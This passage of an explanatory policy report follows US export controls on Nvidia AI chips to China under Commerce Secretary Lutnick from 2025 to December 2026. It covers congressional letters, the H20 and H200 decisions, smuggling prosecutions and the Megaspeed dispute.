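Warren and Hawley wrote to Lutnick on 3 February, two days after his written answers were due. In the Senate Banking Committee's copy of the letter, they began by quoting his promises to be "very strong" and to make "no" mean no, and added, "We agree."

Lutnick had blamed China, but Warren and Hawley blamed the Commerce Department for giving in to lobbyists. They wrote that lobbying had delayed the H800 fix "for over a year", and that in that time the industry shipped tens of thousands of restricted chips to "shady brokers" in Singapore and other countries, who smuggled them into China.

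They overstated the delay. BIS issued its two rules a year and ten days apart, so lobbying could have caused a full year's delay only if the bureau had been ready to correct the first rule as soon as it came out. They concluded, more carefully, that with prompt and properly enforced controls DeepSeek would probably not have been able to train R1 "as effectively".

They urged Lutnick to take four steps as soon as he was in office:

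1. Strengthen the AI diffusion rule, which Nvidia and other companies wanted Trump to weaken or repeal.
2. Restrict the H20 and similar chips. Warren and Hawley argued that computing power for running AI models matters at least as much as power for training them, and that China would use it for its military and for surveillance.
3. Crack down on smuggling, with "know-your-customer" rules to keep American companies from selling to fronts for blacklisted Chinese firms.
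4. Add the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT to the Entity List, and extend the ban to foreign-made products that rely on American technology. Advanced AI chips need very fast memory, which the United States had barred from China and which CXMT was close to making in large quantities.

The letter also listed violations that the government had left unpunished. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had used American technology to make advanced chips for Huawei. Several of SMIC's plants could still buy American equipment even though SMIC itself was on the Entity List. Sugon, a supercomputer maker that supplies the Chinese military, was reportedly still getting American technology through an alias, Nettrix.

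Warren and Hawley asked Lutnick to answer three questions by 18 February. They asked whether he would investigate how DeepSeek had obtained its chips and close the gaps it had used, whether he would blacklist Nettrix and the remaining SMIC plants, and what he would do about chips diverted through Singapore. They also asked him to protect BIS from industry influence, including by hiring senior staff who had never worked for the industry or its lobbyists.

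These requests were far more useful than the questions at the hearing because anyone could later check whether he had met them, for example by looking for Nettrix on the Entity List. The requests also dealt with the gaps in the rules, which Lutnick's tariffs could not close.

Three weeks later, Warren described Lutnick's views on export controls to Kessler. She cited press reports of the hearing and did not mention a reply to the letter.

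### The vote, and the questions for Kessler

Cruz scheduled the Senate Commerce Committee's meeting on the nomination for 5 February, two days after the letter, according to the committee's *Senators Agree, Howard Lutnick Will Refocus Commerce Department on American Innovation* (2025). The full Senate confirmed Lutnick 51 to 45 on 18 February, the day his answers to Warren and Hawley were due.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which was considering Kessler's nomination, sent him her questions on 26 February, the day before his own hearing. She too complained of a "whack-a-mole" approach, but she meant the way BIS used the Entity List. Huawei, SMIC and Sugon had all created aliases to keep buying American technology after BIS listed them. She proposed making each listing cover a company's subsidiaries and affiliates automatically, and requiring American sellers to check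 their customers more thoroughly.

She asked Kessler to report within 180 days on the tools and resources BIS needed to catch violators, and to update the chip controls at least once a year. She also asked him to commit to not taking pay from any company BIS regulates for at least four years after leaving the bureau. She raised the risk in Lutnick's plan to tie export controls to trade by asking whether Kessler would ever take a company off the Entity List, or relax controls on semiconductors, at Xi Jinping's request.

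## Did Lutnick tighten chip export controls once in office?

Lutnick tightened controls at first. In 2025 his department barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Within months, the Trump administration reversed the H20 ban and suspended the blacklist extension during trade talks with Beijing. Trump made the biggest decisions himself, and Lutnick defended them. But by November 2026, other officials were accusing Lutnick of holding up anti-smuggling action that Trump had approved.

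### The H20 ban and its reversal

Export controls tightened in Lutnick's first months, much as he had promised. In March 2025 BIS added dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, including Nettrix, the Sugon alias that Warren and Hawley had asked him about. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, a restriction the two senators had also asked for. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory it could no longer sell.

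BIS imposed the requirement by writing to the company and did not change its published limits, so it could also drop the requirement without publishing a new rule.

In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. It acted amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and promised a replacement but had not decided what it would contain. The decision removed caps that Warren and Hawley had wanted Lutnick to strengthen, on third countries through which chips might reach China, though it did not allow Nvidia to sell anything new to China itself. BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, and until then companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied.

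In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Lutnick explained the decision to CNBC by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that America should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also told Reuters that the sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers badly needed. China had restricted the magnets in April in retaliation for Trump's tariffs.

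The two explanations don't fit together well. If selling the H20 served American interests anyway, then allowing it was no concession, and China had no reason to give up anything in return. If it was a concession, the government had traded away a control it had justified on security grounds three months earlier.

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging fees for licence applications. It also did not restrict how Chinese buyers used the chips.

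Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior officials in Beijing.

### The subsidiaries rule and the trade truce

BIS's next big step was a rule, published on 30 September 2025, that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Warren had proposed something very similar to Kessler in February. The rule meant that a listed company could no longer escape the restrictions by creating a new subsidiary, but it would not have stopped an independent broker or a shell company whose owners hid their stake.

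China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi then agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. Each side suspended its new controls for a year, including the US subsidiaries rule, which had been in force for about six weeks. The United States also lowered some tariffs.

A year later both governments extended the truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China announced that it would keep its controls on 16 American companies and organisations suspended for two more months, as part of implementing what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

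Lutnick had told the Senate that tariffs would make China accept export controls. His argument depended on China being unable to threaten trade in return. Trump raised tariffs, at one point to 145% on most Chinese goods, and China responded by withholding minerals that American factories depend on. Washington then gave up export controls to get the minerals back.

Trump made concessions on the H20 and the subsidiaries rule, but he kept the ban on Blackwell chips.

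### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. He went much further than he had with the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its computing score is nearly seven times the H20's. It also reads memory faster than the H100 or the H20.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review, subject to several conditions:

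- The exporter must show that American customers can get enough of the chips, and that making them for China will not use up factory capacity those customers need.
- Its sales to China may not exceed half of what it sells in the United States.
- The buyer must have adequate security procedures and may not put the chips to military use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

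Nvidia shipped the chips from Taiwan, where they are made, through the United States rather than straight to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This got around the ban on export taxes, because the government may tax imports. The arrangement oddly resembled Lutnick's plan to back export controls with tariffs, except that the government collects this tariff only when it allows a sale.

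Four days after Trump's announcement, Warren and six other Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick. They quoted his demand at the confirmation hearing that China "stop using our tools to compete with us", and said his department now appeared to be handing out favours to the chief executives best at wooing Trump. They noted that, hours before the announcement, the Justice Department had revealed that it had broken up a ring smuggling the same chips into China. They also asked whether Lutnick would approve a licence for DeepSeek.

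### The case for and against selling

The administration argues that sales of older chips keep China dependent on the United States. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch. If they can't buy from Nvidia, their money goes to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can use it to catch up. Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick of this, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

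In April 2026 Lutnick said that the "best chips" are not sold in China. That was accurate for legal sales, since the B200, an early Blackwell chip, scores a little over twice as high as the H200. But it was less reassuring than his earlier defence of the H20, because the H200 was much closer to the best chips than the H20 had been.

The dependence argument also holds only if China cooperates, and Beijing would rather its companies bought Chinese chips. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American allowance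 was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese chips had taken over much of the market. Rationing imports lets Beijing fill gaps in its computing power while building up its own chip industry.

Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost around $30,000, that would be about 80,000 H200s, well above the 50,000 Hopper chips SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to in early 2025.

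Critics in both parties think any such sale is a mistake. The seven Democrats argued that H200s were scarce, so selling them to China could leave fewer for American start-ups, universities and national laboratories. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, told Huang that his support for selling older chips was "totally unacceptable".

The administration was less divided on this point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted tougher action on smuggling, but he too saw no need for new limits on older chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

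### Money, prosecutions and Huang's admission

Lutnick had promised Moran that strong enforcement would be a hallmark of his tenure. On 4 June 2025, he told the subcommittee Moran chairs that BIS and the Justice Department had achieved 22 convictions, 32 arrests, 38 indictments and about $225 million in seized goods, according to Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He did not say what period these figures covered or how many of the cases involved chips. He had been in office for less than four months, so many of the convictions probably came from investigations begun under Biden.

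Lutnick's record on BIS funding is better than his vague written answers suggested. The administration asked Congress to cut the Commerce Department's budget by 16.5% but to raise BIS's from $191 million to $303 million. Congress gave the bureau $235 million for 2026, an increase of 23%. BIS still had few people abroad, and in 2025 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, where many smugglers route chips.

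Federal prosecutors brought several large cases:

- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
- In December 2025 they announced the Texas case that the Democrats mentioned in their letter, which involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with diverting servers to China. The alleged intermediary, a company in Southeast Asia, had bought about $2.5 billion worth.

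The Justice Department brings these cases and BIS agents help to investigate them, so Lutnick deserves only part of the credit. The cases also suggest that smuggling was a bigger problem than Nvidia had admitted. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

Jensen Huang changed his position on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

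Huang also described a new Nvidia system that helps locate chips after they are sold, but he acknowledged that not every customer or country would accept it. When Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers", which made it hard to know who they were.

### Megaspeed and the charge of stalling

The most serious complaint about Lutnick's own conduct concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that American officials suspected of diverting them to China. Caputo and Curi reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. Their sources said Lutnick and Kessler resisted or delayed it each time.

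At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned Trump that the measures "will start a trade war with China". Trump decided to go ahead anyway, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back". The sources also claimed that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied this and did not immediately comment on the rest.

These sources were on the other side of the dispute, so their account needs some caution. But Bessent said much the same in public. He said the Treasury and three other departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Rupar, 2026). Then, on 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a new rule on remote access to chips and, very unusually for an agency, said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

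If the sources reported his warning accurately, Lutnick had reversed his confirmation argument and was now citing the fear of losing trade as a reason for the United States not to tighten its controls.

CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reported that some critics were asking whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang and his ties to Chinese companies had contributed to weak oversight. Cantor Fitzgerald, which he then ran, held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock before Trump nominated him. None of this shows that he acted for private gain, and he had a policy reason for going slowly.

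Trump shares the responsibility. He could have insisted after the first delay in May, but he did not press the matter for six months. The administration acted only after the press reported on Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

### The position in December 2026

The remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November, closes the cloud loophole CSET pointed out in 2023, at least for large users. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined computing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The cluster DeepSeek described for V3 would have been more than twice the threshold.

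The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. All five had faced caps under the AI diffusion rule, most of which BIS formally repealed at the same time. The administration therefore adopted a narrower version of the controls it had abandoned in May 2025.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted.

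Export controls are now stricter on third countries and on renting chips from abroad than they were on the day of Lutnick's confirmation hearing. They are looser on direct sales of the H200 to China, which the government barred then but may now license. The looser rule makes little practical difference for now. Colette Kress, who briefly ran Nvidia after Huang resigned in November, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why. Blackwell chips remain barred, and the subsidiaries rule is suspended until at least 10 January.

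Lutnick's own position is less secure. He agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to subpoena him, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Scott also asked Kessler to testify and told the department to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed.

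Lutnick's department then offered an interview under oath, with a transcript to follow. Hours later, Lutnick agreed to a public hearing and posted "I have nothing to hide", as IANS's *US Commerce Secretary agrees to Dec 17 Senate Banking appearance* (2026) reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed that he will testify voluntarily on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

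In her opening statement at Huang's hearing, Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).
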